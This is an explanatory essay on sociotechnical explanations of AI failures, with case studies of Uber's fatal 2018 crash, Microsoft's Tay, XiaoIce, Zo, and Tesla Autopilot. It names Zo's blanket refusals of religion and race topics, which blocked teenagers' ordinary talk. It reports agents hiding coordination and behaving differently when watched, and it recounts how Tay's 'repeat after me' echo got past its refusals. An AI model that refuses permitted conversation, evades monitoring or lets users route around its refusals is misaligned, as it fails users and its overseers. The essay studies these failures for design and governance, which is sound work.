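# Sociotechnical accounts of AI failure and what they imply for system design and governance

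## What it means to call an AI failure sociotechnical

A sociotechnical system is a technology together with the people, organisations, incentives and rules that determine what it does in use. In a hospital, such a system might include a diagnostic program, the nurses who read its alerts, the managers who bought it and the regulator that allowed it onto the market. A sociotechnical account of a failure treats both the technical parts and the people and institutions around them as causes. In artificial intelligence, this is usually contrasted with an explanation that covers only the model, the trained component that turns inputs into predictions, text or actions.

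The explanation chosen for an AI failure affects who is held responsible for it. If a harm came from a defect in the model, the remedy lies mainly with the developer, who can train and test the model further. If it came from how a company such as a carmaker or website operator used the model, that company (the deployer) could have prevented it, and perhaps a legislator could have too. Responsibility is harder to assign for misuse, meaning use outside what the developer intended or allows. Some misuse is easy to foresee, and a developer who could have foreseen it may share the blame with the person who did it.

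### From coal mines to spacecraft

The word "sociotechnical" dates from just after the Second World War. As Chen and Metcalf recount in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (2024), a group of British sociologists who had worked for the military founded the Tavistock Institute for Human Relations, and one of their first clients was a large English coal mine that was struggling with new machinery. The machines should have raised output per worker substantially, but the miners disliked the new arrangement and slowed down, which cancelled the gain. The researchers observed and interviewed the miners to find out why. Under the old method, small, stable teams had each dug their own short tunnel and been paid by weight, so a team always knew how it was doing and could try to beat its neighbours. The new machines needed many workers at once, and managers measured their output as a whole. The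 old team roles disappeared, along with the skills and rivalries that went with them. The researchers concluded that the mine would recover its efficiency only if its managers treated the machinery and the miners' social organisation as a single unit, for which they coined the term "socio-technical system".

The Tavistock group cared about productivity, but the sociologist Charles Perrow applied similar thinking to disasters in *Normal Accidents* (1984). His argument rests on two properties of systems such as nuclear plants, which Macrae (2022) explains in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*. Interactive complexity means that the parts affect one another in ways that are hard to predict. Tight coupling means that they depend on one another so heavily that a failure in one spreads before anyone can step in. Where a system has both, small disturbances may inevitably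 combine into a breakdown at some point. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they arise from the structure of the system, not because they are frequent.

Diane Vaughan, also a sociologist, studied how organisations carry on despite warnings. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 after a rubber seal failed in cold weather. A few engineers had repeatedly warned against launching below the temperatures the rockets were designed for, but, as Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unsafe at any AUC*, pressures at NASA and its contractor kept those warnings from stopping the launch. Vaughan called the process behind this the normalisation of deviance, in which an organisation comes to accept warning signs as routine because nothing visibly bad has followed from them yet.

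The engineer Nancy Leveson argues that safety is a property of a whole system, so an accident can happen even when no part has failed. Kroll and colleagues describe an example, an American health-care model meant to pick out high-risk patients for extra care. Its developers used past health-care costs as the measure of how ill a patient was. Black patients in the United States spend far less on health care than others with equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated their needs. The developers had explicitly worried about bias but did not see that they had introduced it by choosing to predict costs. A model that predicted costs perfectly would have had the same fault.

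Leveson argues that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, and this is the first of seven lessons that Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies to AI. Dobbe's later policy brief, *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), gives an example of each point. Weather forecasts in aviation are often wrong, yet flying remains safe because real-time measurements correct them and pilots train for sudden changes. Greater accuracy can make facial recognition more harmful if its operators want to persecute someone.

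Safety engineers in this tradition therefore look for hazards, which are states of the whole system that can lead to harm, whether or not harm has yet occurred. Leveson's procedure for finding them, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts from the losses to be avoided and then maps who or what controls each action. Engineers prefer to redesign the system so that it cannot enter a hazardous state. If they can't, they add controls to bring it out of that state. Researchers disagree about whether added controls help. Perrow's side argues that every extra safeguard makes a system more complex and may add risk. Leveson answers that a control helps when engineers derive it from an explicit model of the system and keep checking it against that model, whereas one added later gradually stops matching the system around it.

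In *Unsafe at Any AUC*, Kroll and colleagues bring this literature to the people who build AI. The title adapts *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 attack on the car industry, and replaces speed with "area under the curve", a common score for how well a model performs. They collect six "unlearned lessons" from past disasters. Organisations underestimate risk, reward growth over caution, are always in a rush, discourage bad news, assume that safe components make a safe system, and push responsibility down onto operators and users. Their example of discouraging bad news is Silicon Valley Bank, where an internal stress test showed that a rise in interest rates would reduce the value of the bank's bonds, and the risk department responded by changing the model's assumptions. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, losses on bond sales set off the run that destroyed the bank.

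### The Uber crash of 2018

One accident shows how these ideas apply to a machine-learning system. On 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit, with a single human operator on board, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to Macrae's reconstruction from the federal investigation, the car's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept switching its classification of her between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". At each switch it lost the record of her earlier movement, so it could not work out where she was going. It registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but a rule for avoiding needless hard braking then delayed any response by one second. The operator, who had been looking down, braked 0.7 seconds after the collision.

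Macrae sorts what went wrong into five kinds of risk:

- Structural risk lies in how the parts interact. Here the misclassification prevented the prediction, and the delay rule then prevented a timely response.
- Organisational risk lies in how people arrange and supervise the work. Uber had no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager, and five months earlier it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.
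- Technological risk covers the limits of the perception software. It also covers Uber's reliance on that software alone, since the emergency brake that Volvo had built into the car was off whenever the self-driving system was on.
- Epistemic risk comes from gaps in what people know or take in. Operators regularly met pedestrians crossing mid-block, but the software's handling of them stayed underdeveloped.
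- Cultural risk comes from shared values and pressures. In November 2017 the company reportedly set a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride, and a few days later it took emergency braking out of the self-driving system.

Macrae derived the framework from a single accident and calls it provisional. Much of the evidence about Uber's culture comes from press reports with sources inside the company, but the official finding is consistent with it. Dobbe notes that the National Transportation Safety Board gave the operator's conduct as the probable cause, then listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against their complacency. The Board attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide. Kroll and colleagues see this as a "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Elish's term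 for a person who absorbs the blame for the failure of a larger system. The label fits only in part, because records indicate that the operator's phone was streaming a television show. But Uber's whole test programme depended on operators' attention, and researchers had warned since the 1980s that people make poor backups for automation because their attention fades when they are not in active control.

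### Three claims under one word

People who call AI failures sociotechnical may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others.

The mildest claim, which hardly anyone disputes, is that social factors contribute to AI failures. Chen and Metcalf hold this view and add that technical analysis remains necessary. In *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, Curtis, Iyer and colleagues (2025) propose extending AI safety research in this direction. The colleagues include Victoria Krakovna and David Krueger, who are better known for technical work. The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, went somewhat further in the journal *Science* in 2023, writing that only a sociotechnical approach could truly limit the dangers of advanced AI. Lazar, in *Advocating for Sociotechnical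 AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, sums up the article as a case against a narrow technical approach. This position makes social analysis indispensable but does not rank it above technical work. At a Stanford workshop in November 2023, which Valenzuela and Harding (2024) describe in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, Lazar asked for deep technical work together with an equally robust understanding of incentives and power.

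A bolder claim is that social factors usually matter more than defects in the model. Kroll and colleagues come closest to this when they write that the hazards in past catastrophes were well known beforehand, that social, political and economic factors kept people from acting on them, and that the same conditions exist across the AI industry. Dobbe quotes a comparable judgement from Leveson, that flawed requirements rather than coding errors caused nearly all the serious software accidents of the preceding twenty years. Flawed requirements are at least partly a social failure, since they tend to arise when the people who understand the work have to explain it to the people who write the code.

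Both judgements are generalisations from other industries, and it is uncertain how well they apply to AI. Nobody writes out the behaviour of a large language model line by line, and Kroll and colleagues ask whether Leveson's methods need changing for systems that learn from examples. Chen and Metcalf also insist that the social and the technical are inextricable. If that is literally true, asking which matters more is like asking whether length or width contributes more to the area of a rectangle, so anyone who wants to rank the causes has to give up a little of the original theory.

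Another claim, about assessment, is that nobody can establish that an AI system is safe by examining its model alone. This could be true even if bad models caused most accidents. Dobbe makes the strongest version of the claim, that AI models cannot be safe in isolation, and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. Kroll and colleagues agree that benchmark scores for safety or fairness describe a component and do not on their own establish that anything is safe in use.

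The most persuasive argument for the claim about assessment concerns misuse and comes from Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*. They point out that a phishing email is just an email that mentions an urgent deadline and asks the reader to click a link. The malicious content is on the linked page, which the model that wrote the email never receives, so a developer could stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails. They allow exceptions for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children, and say that their argument applies less strongly to accidents and bias. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply published that May, objects that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model. That is right, but it doesn't settle how to assess safety, because an engineer can fix something in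 a model and still have to look elsewhere to learn whether the result is safe.

The claim about assessment also affects what to expect from the defences developers place around their models. A filter is a component, often a second model acting as a classifier, that blocks forbidden inputs or outputs. Exploit prevention means finding and closing flaws that let a user, or text from outside, make a system do what it should not. Monitoring means watching a system in use to detect harm or abuse and act on it. Kroll and colleagues regard filters as component-level fixes, and they suspect that monitoring after release shifts responsibility onto operators and users. Their suspicion about monitoring seems too broad. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that a developer reviewing an account can consider hundreds of queries together, and perhaps the resulting attack, while a model or filter has to judge one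 request at a time. Such monitoring leaves responsibility with the developer, and it depends at least as much on staff with the time and authority to act as on software.

### The case for blaming the model

Many researchers think sociotechnical accounts focus on the wrong thing, because the main problem is misalignment in highly capable models, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developer or user intended. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes a blunt version of this view from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that warns of human extinction from AI. The institute says that until someone solves the alignment problem, "the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether". On this view the danger originates inside the model, but institutions still matter because stopping development would be a political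 act.

The reasoning depends on a distinction in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) between harms from incompetence, where a system is bad at its task, and harms from misdirected competence, where a system is very good at something that people do not want. Safety science developed around seals, valves, reactors and tired operators, which do not look for gaps in the inspection schedule. A sufficiently capable model with the wrong aims might look for such gaps and try to get past its safeguards. If it would do so in any setting, studying one setting adds little, which is why much of the work on the most advanced models examines them apart from any application. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call such work "upstream" safety and give as an example tests of whether a model can evade human control. Traditional engineering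 is "downstream" because it assesses a system for a specific use, such as a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather.

Kroll and colleagues mostly decline this argument. They reject questions about risk "from AI" in itself, especially where these draw attention away from the systems people use now, and they describe the worst scenarios as speculation about future inventions. That dismissal is hard to reconcile with findings that Großmann collects from experiments with existing AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal through many steps, using tools such as a browser. Monitoring became less reliable when the agents knew they were being observed, and agents could hide their coordination inside innocent-looking messages. The discipline relies on inspection, and components that change their behavior when inspected are new to it.

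A model's surroundings still matter when the model itself is misaligned. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which applies Perrow to organisations that use AI, points out that weak permissions can widen a system's access, poor evaluation can miss dangerous behaviour, and incentives can favour release while serious doubts remain. Each of these gives a misaligned model an opportunity to do harm that it would otherwise lack. The same work holds that an organisation can produce a dangerous outcome without a misaligned model or a malicious person. Großmann adds that perfectly aligning each system would not be enough, because well-aligned systems can still do damage collectively through competition and feedback among them.

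Much of the dispute is therefore about which systems people have in mind. The historical record supports the system-safety writers, but it is weak evidence about components that can work around their safeguards, because almost none of the accidents in it involved such components.

### An objection, and two questions

A sceptic could object that calling a failure "sociotechnical" explains nothing, because the label fits every failure. People design, sell, operate and regulate every AI system, and an investigator who looks for incentives and deadlines behind an accident will find them. Kroll and colleagues define an AI system so broadly that it includes cultural beliefs and political and economic forces, which leaves very little out. Their six lessons are open to a similar doubt. Plenty of companies rush their work and dislike bad news without ever having a disaster, so a study of disasters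 alone cannot show how much those habits raise the risk of one.

Chen and Metcalf admit that people use "sociotechnical" loosely. They note that some official documents never define it, and suggest that some technologists have used it to dismiss problems they would rather leave to others. Even careful writers use the word in more than one sense. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, first uses it to describe how models, users and settings jointly produce harm. It then contrasts "sociotechnical issues" such as misuse and weak governance with technical failures such as hallucination. The first sense covers every incident in the study, but the second covers only some of them.

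The rival term "misalignment" can also become a catch-all. Großmann notes that nobody can observe an intention directly, so after almost any bad outcome someone can say it was unintended.

The way out is to ask for specifics. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes this a condition for using Perrow at all: whoever applies the theory to a particular AI deployment owes an account of the interactions that mattered there. For any given case, two questions get most of the way:

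1. Would the harm have occurred if only the model had behaved better?
2. Would it have occurred if only the use, the product or the organisation had changed?

If a better model would have prevented the harm and no change around the model would have, the failure was technical in any useful sense, and calling it sociotechnical adds nothing. If only a change in use, product or organisation would have prevented the harm, further work on the model does not address the failure. When the harm required both a defect in the model and the setting in which it was used, changing either would have been enough, and the remaining question is which change would have been cheaper and more certain to work. Occasionally neither change alone would have been enough, because the model and the organisation were each bad enough to cause the harm independently.

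The answers are useful only if "behaved better" and "changed" have definite meanings. "Behaved better" has to mean better by a standard that people could have set in advance, which Großmann also requires of any judgement about alignment. It also has to mean better given the information the model had, so a model that unknowingly wrote a routine email for a criminal did not misbehave. "Changed" has to refer to a specific step that somebody could have taken at the time. Never releasing a product would prevent every harm it could do, so that answer counts only where someone already had good reason to hold the product back.

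Leveson might still distrust the exercise. Dobbe, following her, warns that people searching for root causes tend to single out technical faults and operator errors and miss the conditions that made them likely. The warning applies to an investigator who stops at the first change that would have helped. But an investigator can ask the two questions without assuming a single root cause, and the second leads directly to the conditions that concern Leveson. The answers do not measure how much each cause contributed, and deciding whether social factors usually matter more would require evidence from many incidents.

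In the Uber crash, a better model would very probably have saved Herzberg. If the software had recognised her as a pedestrian and predicted her path when it first detected her, the car would have had more than five seconds to slow down, and police investigators calculated that she needed to walk only another 2.1 feet to get clear. A change that required no better model would probably have saved her too. Macrae reports the investigators' finding that Volvo's own emergency brake, a relatively simple and reliable system, would likely have prevented a fatal collision if Uber had left it switched on.

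## Tay, 2016: users turn a chatbot abusive in a day

Many users tried to break Microsoft's chatbot Tay, whereas nobody was trying to make Uber's car fail. Tay went live on 23 March 2016 on Twitter and two messaging apps, with the persona of an American woman of about nineteen. According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), engineers trained Tay on anonymised public data and material by professional comedians, and planned for it to learn more language from its users. Within sixteen hours it had tweeted more than 95,000 times, and Microsoft suspended the account. Some of its tweets had denied the Holocaust, praised Hitler and insulted Zoe Quinn, a game developer who was already a frequent target of online abuse. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) adds that Microsoft reactivated the account seven days later and quickly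 took it down again.

### What the users did, and what Microsoft kept to itself

The most detailed reconstruction is by Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, who published it that week on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). He found a thread about Tay that began at 11:00 on launch day on /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan. For almost six hours, people there baited the bot more or less at random and, in his reading, did little harm. At about 16:50, a Twitter user discovered by chance that Tay would post whatever text followed the words "repeat after me". Five minutes later, someone posted instructions and a demonstration on the board.

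One exchange in BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* shows why the trick was so useful. When a user tried to get an antisemitic remark out of Tay, it replied that it did not comment on such issues, but it repeated the remark when the user told it to. Sources at Microsoft said Tay had some filters for vulgarity and the like, but whatever produced the first refusal evidently did not cover repeated text. A picture game had a similar gap. Tay would circle a face in a photo and post a caption over it, and users sent in photos of Hitler.

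Most retellings give a different explanation, that users taught Tay to be abusive. *Decoding the Black Box* (2025) still presents the case as an attack on a learning algorithm and recommends safeguards against data poisoning, the planting of bad examples in the material a system learns from. The teaching explanation has less evidence behind it than its popularity suggests. Thomas first wrote that the repeated text entered Tay's language system and resurfaced later, but he withdrew the claim because he could not find an example.

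Tay also posted offensive tweets that did not repeat users' words. When someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". On launch day, a reporter for MIT Technology Review got an obscene remark about Taylor Swift with hardly any provocation. IEEE Spectrum takes the Gervais tweet as a sign that Tay had absorbed the trolls' language. But the sentence could equally have come from the text Microsoft used before launch, and Thomas thought it looked like ordinary garbled output from a large body of writing.

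Microsoft has published neither Tay's logs nor its code, which could have settled the matter. When reporters asked how Tay worked, the company called the technology "part of the special sauce", according to BuzzFeed News. Outsiders therefore don't know whether anyone wrote the repeat function on purpose, what the filters covered, or how soon (if at all) one user's words could turn up in a reply to another. In Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), Thomas attributed the function to ALICE, an old open-source chatbot library with rules of this kind, and inferred that Microsoft had reused such a library and forgotten to remove the rule. When he tried ALICE online, however, "repeat after me" produced only three dots, though a different command, "repeat this", made it echo him. His theory is plausible but unproven, and he acknowledged that he had no access to Tay's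 code.

The remedy depends on whether Tay was repeating users' text or making offensive remarks unprompted. Better learning would not have stopped the echoes, but removing the repeat feature or applying the existing refusals to repeated text would have. Preventing the unprompted remarks would have required cleaner data or a better model. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) concluded from Tay's timeline that many of the nastiest tweets were copies, but nobody outside Microsoft has published a count.

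### Peter Lee's apology

Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised on 25 March in a blog post, *Learning from Tay's introduction*. He wrote that the team had done "a lot of filtering", run user studies with diverse groups, and stress-tested Tay under a variety of conditions "to make interacting with Tay a positive experience". He also wrote that the team had prepared for many types of abuse, so some hostile testing probably took place. But given the stated aim of the stress tests, the team may have mostly checked whether well-meaning people enjoyed using Tay, and done little to find out whether testers could make it post something vile. This inference rests on a single clause, so it is tentative.

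Lee added that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay", and that Microsoft had made a "critical oversight" for this specific attack. These are computer security terms, and they suggest a single flaw that engineers can patch. Vanian (2016) pointed out at the time, in *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, that Lee did not describe the flaw. Lee did, however, take "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time". People don't usually accept responsibility for missing something nobody could have foreseen, so this reads as an admission that the possibility was foreseeable.

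In the last paragraph, Lee wrote that Microsoft would do everything possible to limit technical exploits but could not fully predict all possible misuse "without learning from mistakes", and that good AI required repeated trials with many people, "often in public forums". These general claims are hard to dispute, but they do not show that the attack on Tay was unpredictable. Lee never quite said that it was, though a reader could easily get that impression.

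Lee also called the challenges "just as much social as they are technical", because AI systems feed off both good and bad interactions with people. By the social side, he meant the users. He did not say who had decided to open Tay to all of Twitter at once, who was watching it on the first day, or who had the authority to switch it off. Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) complain in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* that they could not tell from Lee's post how closely anyone had monitored Tay, or whether Microsoft withdrew it because staff noticed the tweets or because the public objected.

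Members of the public tended to overlook the company too. Neff and Nagy collected 1,000 tweets, each from a different user, posted under three Tay hashtags between 23 March and 6 April 2016, limiting the sample to tweets that commented on the bot's actions or personality. They sorted the tweets by wording and tone, compared notes to catch each other's blind spots, and found two recurring themes. Some users described Tay as an innocent victim that humanity, Twitter or millennials had corrupted. *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (2025) records a similar protest, in which users adopted the hashtag #JusticeForTay after Microsoft began editing the bot's tweets. Other users in Neff and Nagy's sample described Tay as a threat and compared it to Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films.

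Neither theme leaves much room for the more ordinary possibility that Microsoft had designed a product badly. Neff and Nagy find both unsatisfying and propose the term "symbiotic agency" for what happened, meaning that users and software acted through each other. They give no figures for how common each theme was, and they selected tweets about Tay's personality, which favoured people who already talked about it as a person. So although the study is good evidence of the ways people described Tay, it doesn't reliably show what most people thought.

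### Unpredictable, or only unpredicted

Several people who built chatbots thought the abuse was easy to foresee. Sinders (2016), in *Microsoft's Tay is an Example of Bad Design*, wrote the day after the launch that Twitter had a long history of harassment, especially of women, and that a bot that people can teach to be racist is badly designed. She thought ordinary users could cause this, because people push at any device to find out where it breaks, much as players run into the walls of a video game. Quinn tweeted that designers who were not asking how their product could hurt someone had failed. Azeem Azhar, an AI commentator, said in Business Insider's *Here's why Microsoft's teen chatbot turned into a genocidal racist* that internet users had been pulling stunts like this for nearly two decades.

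All of them were writing with hindsight, but some of the evidence predates Tay. Neff and Nagy cite a 2001 study which found that people talking to chatbots tended to be rude and domineering. Miller and colleagues argued in 2008 that not knowing what a learning program will do does not excuse the people who deploy it. Bot makers also customarily used lists of forbidden words as a safeguard, and *Let's Talk About Race* (Schlesinger, O'Hara and Taylor, 2018) describes their disbelief that Microsoft had apparently not used one.

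Tay's own replies are also evidence that somebody at Microsoft had been thinking about trolls. Sinders noticed that Tay had prepared answers about Eric Garner, a Black man who died after a New York police officer put him in a chokehold. Thomas found one about Gamergate, a harassment campaign against women in video games, although Sinders had thought that topic was unprotected.

In Microsoft's defense, Alex Champandard, an AI researcher who ran a Twitter bot, told Popular Science in *Here's How We Prevent The Next Racist Chatbot* that people could get most reply bots to post incendiary text and that the owner couldn't control it. 4chan's users also needed most of a working day to find the exploit, even though they were trying hard. But they were searching from outside. If the echo was a written rule, as Thomas believes, Microsoft's staff could have read through the rules, and one that publishes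 any stranger's words under the company's name ought to have stood out.

What people would attempt was much easier to predict than how they would manage it. That strangers would try to make a corporate Twitter bot praise Hitler was about as safe a bet as anyone can make about the internet. Which phrase would do it was harder to guess, but plenty of defences work without knowing the phrase. A week after the launch, MIT Technology Review (2016) ran through the fixes that people had already suggested, among them a list of terms to avoid, a ban on using newly learned material in public, and a human moderator. For the purposes of design, then, the attack was unpredicted by this team and not unpredictable. (Courts apply a foreseeability test of their own, which comes up with Tesla's Autopilot.)

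Miller and colleagues regard human monitoring during the first 24 hours as the minimum. If staff had checked tweets before they went out, the attackers would have had no audience and would not have known whether they had succeeded. Tay posted 95,000 tweets in sixteen hours, or about 100 a minute. At ten seconds per tweet, about seventeen people reading at any one time could have kept up with the average flow. Rob Dubbin, who ran a bot called Olivia Taters and deleted its offensive tweets by hand, was shocked at how much Tay posted, and Boing Boing (2016) quotes an article that judged his approach impossible at that rate. It would have been impossible for one hobbyist, but not for a team of that size. Microsoft could also have made the bot tweet less.

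Lee's argument for learning in public still has some merit. Despite his criticism, Azhar thought that AI systems would have to learn somewhere like the real world, and Sinders agreed that engineers need to see how their creations break. User studies are unlikely to recruit anyone as persistent as the users of a 4chan board. This supports contact with the public, but not Tay's instant, unreviewed publication to everybody, including people like Quinn who had never agreed to take part. Miller and colleagues compare the launch to an experiment that a university's review board would probably have rejected. They would have had Microsoft start with volunteers and controlled conversations, then move to a limited release.

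Bots built on the Pandorabots platform can remember details within a conversation, but a human supervisor has to approve anything they retain for use with everyone. The company's chief executive, Lauren Kunze, said in Quartz's *Microsoft's politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one* that 4chan users had organised several times to corrupt a Pandorabots bot called Mitsuku and had failed. She had a product to promote, but requiring human approval is sensible.

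### XiaoIce, a similar bot in China

Lee introduced Tay as a follow-up to XiaoIce, a Microsoft chatbot that some 40 million people were using in China. Zhou, Li and Gao (2018), in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, count more than 660 million XiaoIce users since its release in 2014. Neff and Nagy call the two bots' code functionally similar and observe that it behaved well on Chinese networks but turned into "a racist sociopath" on American ones. If the code really was the same, this is strong evidence that the social setting made the difference.

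Unfortunately, XiaoIce and Tay differed in many other ways too. XiaoIce learned from a heavily censored web, and Vanian notes that the authorities would probably have shut down anyone who tried what 4chan did. Microsoft also restricted the bot. *Microsoft Confirms Its Chinese-Language Chatbot Filters Certain Topics* (Lui, 2016) reports that it gave evasive answers about the Tiananmen Square massacre. Neff and Nagy mention that the Chinese networks were less public, which would have given a troll a smaller audience. XiaoIce's developers also had well over a year to find its flaws before Tay appeared, and nobody outside the company knows whether XiaoIce ever had a repeat function.

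Censorship is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Microsoft ran a similar bot in Japan, which has nothing like China's controls, and BuzzFeed News reports no comparable trouble there. XiaoIce also got into trouble in China, where Tencent removed it from a chat app in 2017 after it told a user that its "China dream is to go to America", according to Fortune (2017). Few Americans would have called that reply a malfunction, so the comparison shows fairly clearly that the setting affects which outputs count as failures and who intervenes. It is much weaker evidence about how far Twitter's users, rather than Tay's design, caused the collapse.

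### Zo and the cost of refusing whole topics

Nine months after Tay, Microsoft released a successor called Zo, at first on the messaging app Kik. Bloomberg's *Microsoft's New Chatbot Zo Won't Talk Politics or Racism* reported that it would not discuss politics, Brexit or Black Lives Matter. A writer for Quartz talked to Zo on and off for more than a year and tried pairs of similar messages. Zo responded to "I get bullied sometimes" with sympathy and asked what had happened. When the writer added "for being Muslim", Zo declined to talk about religion. It accepted a mention of church on Sunday but dismissed a message about a song that had "played at my bar mitzvah". Microsoft had built Zo for teenagers, and Jewish or Muslim teenagers would have met these refusals far more often than trolls.

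Schlesinger and colleagues, one of whom worked at Microsoft Research, explain how crude filters produce this kind of result. A simple blocklist rejects any message that contains a forbidden string of letters, even inside a longer word. One widely available list for Twitter bots blocked "homogenous" and "Pakistan" because each begins with a slur. Its creator, Darius Kazemi, said he was willing to block a few such words to catch more slurs. That trade is reasonable for a hobbyist's joke bot but not for a product meant to talk to anybody about their life. Microsoft has not said exactly how Zo's filter worked, and described it to Quartz as a mixture of machine learning, rules and human input, but Zo likewise refused messages without regard to context, a problem that present-day classifiers are meant to reduce.

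The filter also let offensive replies through. In 2017, when a BuzzFeed News reporter asked Zo about healthcare, it called the Quran "very violent" in its fourth message. After Schlesinger and colleagues chatted with Zo about A Tribe Called Red, a Canadian group that mixes hip-hop with First Nations music, it answered an unrelated question with "Choctaw", the name of a people from the other end of the continent. They found the reply demeaning, and no list of bad words would have caught it.

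These few conversations, mostly with people looking for faults, show that both kinds of error happened, but not how often. It is harder to tell whether the broad filter protected Zo from the kind of attack that corrupted Tay. Zo lasted until 2019, but Microsoft told BuzzFeed News in 2017 that it had seen no coordinated attempt to corrupt it.

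## Tesla Autopilot and the legal duty to plan for foreseeable misuse

Unlike the people who deliberately made Tay misbehave, most of the drivers who misused Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, presumably wanted it to work and got into trouble because they trusted it and stopped watching the road. A manufacturer could predict this misuse without having to anticipate malicious users. American regulators and courts have spent years on how much the manufacturer is then legally required to do about it.

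### How Autopilot divides the work

Autopilot combines two features, according to *ODI Resume* (2024), a closing summary by investigators at the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Traffic-Aware Cruise Control holds a set speed and slows the car behind other vehicles, and Autosteer keeps the car in its lane. The Society of Automotive Engineers classes this combination as Level 2 automation, in which the software steers, accelerates and brakes while a human constantly supervises and takes over when necessary.

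The driver also decides where to use Autosteer. In the owner's manual for the 2019 Model S, Tesla told drivers to use it only on highways and limited-access roads, but the software let them switch it on elsewhere, as Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida noted in the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

In those cars, Tesla checked the driver's attention by detecting hands on the wheel. If the system detected none, it sounded warnings, and after enough of these it locked the driver out of Autosteer for the rest of the drive, which the court record calls a "strikeout". A driver could undo a strikeout by pulling over, shifting into Park and shifting back into Drive. Hands are also a poor measure of attention, since a driver can hold the wheel while looking at a phone. Some manufacturers monitored the driver with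 a camera instead, though only four cars did so in 2019, according to Tesla's motion to overturn the verdict in the case described below (Tesla, 2025).

Supervising such a system gets harder as the system gets better. If a car drifted out of its lane every mile, its driver would correct it constantly and stay alert. If the driver has to intervene only once in several thousand miles, they get almost no practice at it, and long experience suggests to them that it is fine to look away. Robert Sumwalt, as chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), acknowledged that highly automated systems can make drivers complacent because the systems seem so reliable. An improvement to the software can therefore prevent some crashes and cause others by making drivers less watchful. The engineering alone can't show which effect is larger, so it has to be measured.

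Uber's test operator in Tempe faced the same problem, but she was an employee whose job was to monitor the car. Tesla left the monitoring to customers who had paid for a car that would do more of the driving.

### What the regulator found in 956 crashes

NHTSA opened its investigation in August 2021, after a series of crashes at scenes where emergency crews were working, and closed it in April 2024. Its investigators reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had alleged that Autopilot was in use. They set aside 489, mostly because the data were too thin, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot turned out to be off. They sorted the other 467 into three groups:

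- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or obstacle in its path, although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the collision or soften it.
- In 145, the car lost its grip on a wet or otherwise slippery road and left it.
- In 111, the driver's own steering switched Autosteer off, apparently without the driver realising, and the car left the road.

The frontal crashes did the most harm, with 14 deaths and 49 injuries. A companion document, NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), gives the evidence that drivers were not looking. Investigators had enough data on 109 of these crashes to estimate how long the hazard would have been visible. In 59 of them it was at least five seconds, and in 19 of those it was ten seconds or more. In a set of 135 crashes with a reconstructed driver response, 82 percent of drivers either never braked or braked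 less than a second before impact.

The most damaging finding for Tesla is that these drivers had satisfied its attention checks and were still not watching the road. They had done so without a deliberate workaround, such as hanging a weight on the wheel.

Investigators also compared Autopilot with similar systems from other manufacturers and called Tesla an outlier. When drivers of the other cars nudged the wheel, lane-centring paused and then resumed. Autopilot resisted the nudge and then switched Autosteer off, which discouraged drivers from taking part in the steering. Cruise control stayed on, so a driver could easily believe the car was still steering itself. Investigators closely examined a subset of 55 crashes that followed an override, and 43 of them happened less than five seconds after it. They also criticised the name "Autopilot" because it suggests that the driver is not in control,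 whereas other companies used words like "assist" or "team".

NHTSA concluded that Tesla had combined weak checks on driver attention with a permissive system, and that the resulting gap between what drivers expected and what the car could do "led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". It identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which such misuse apparently played a part.

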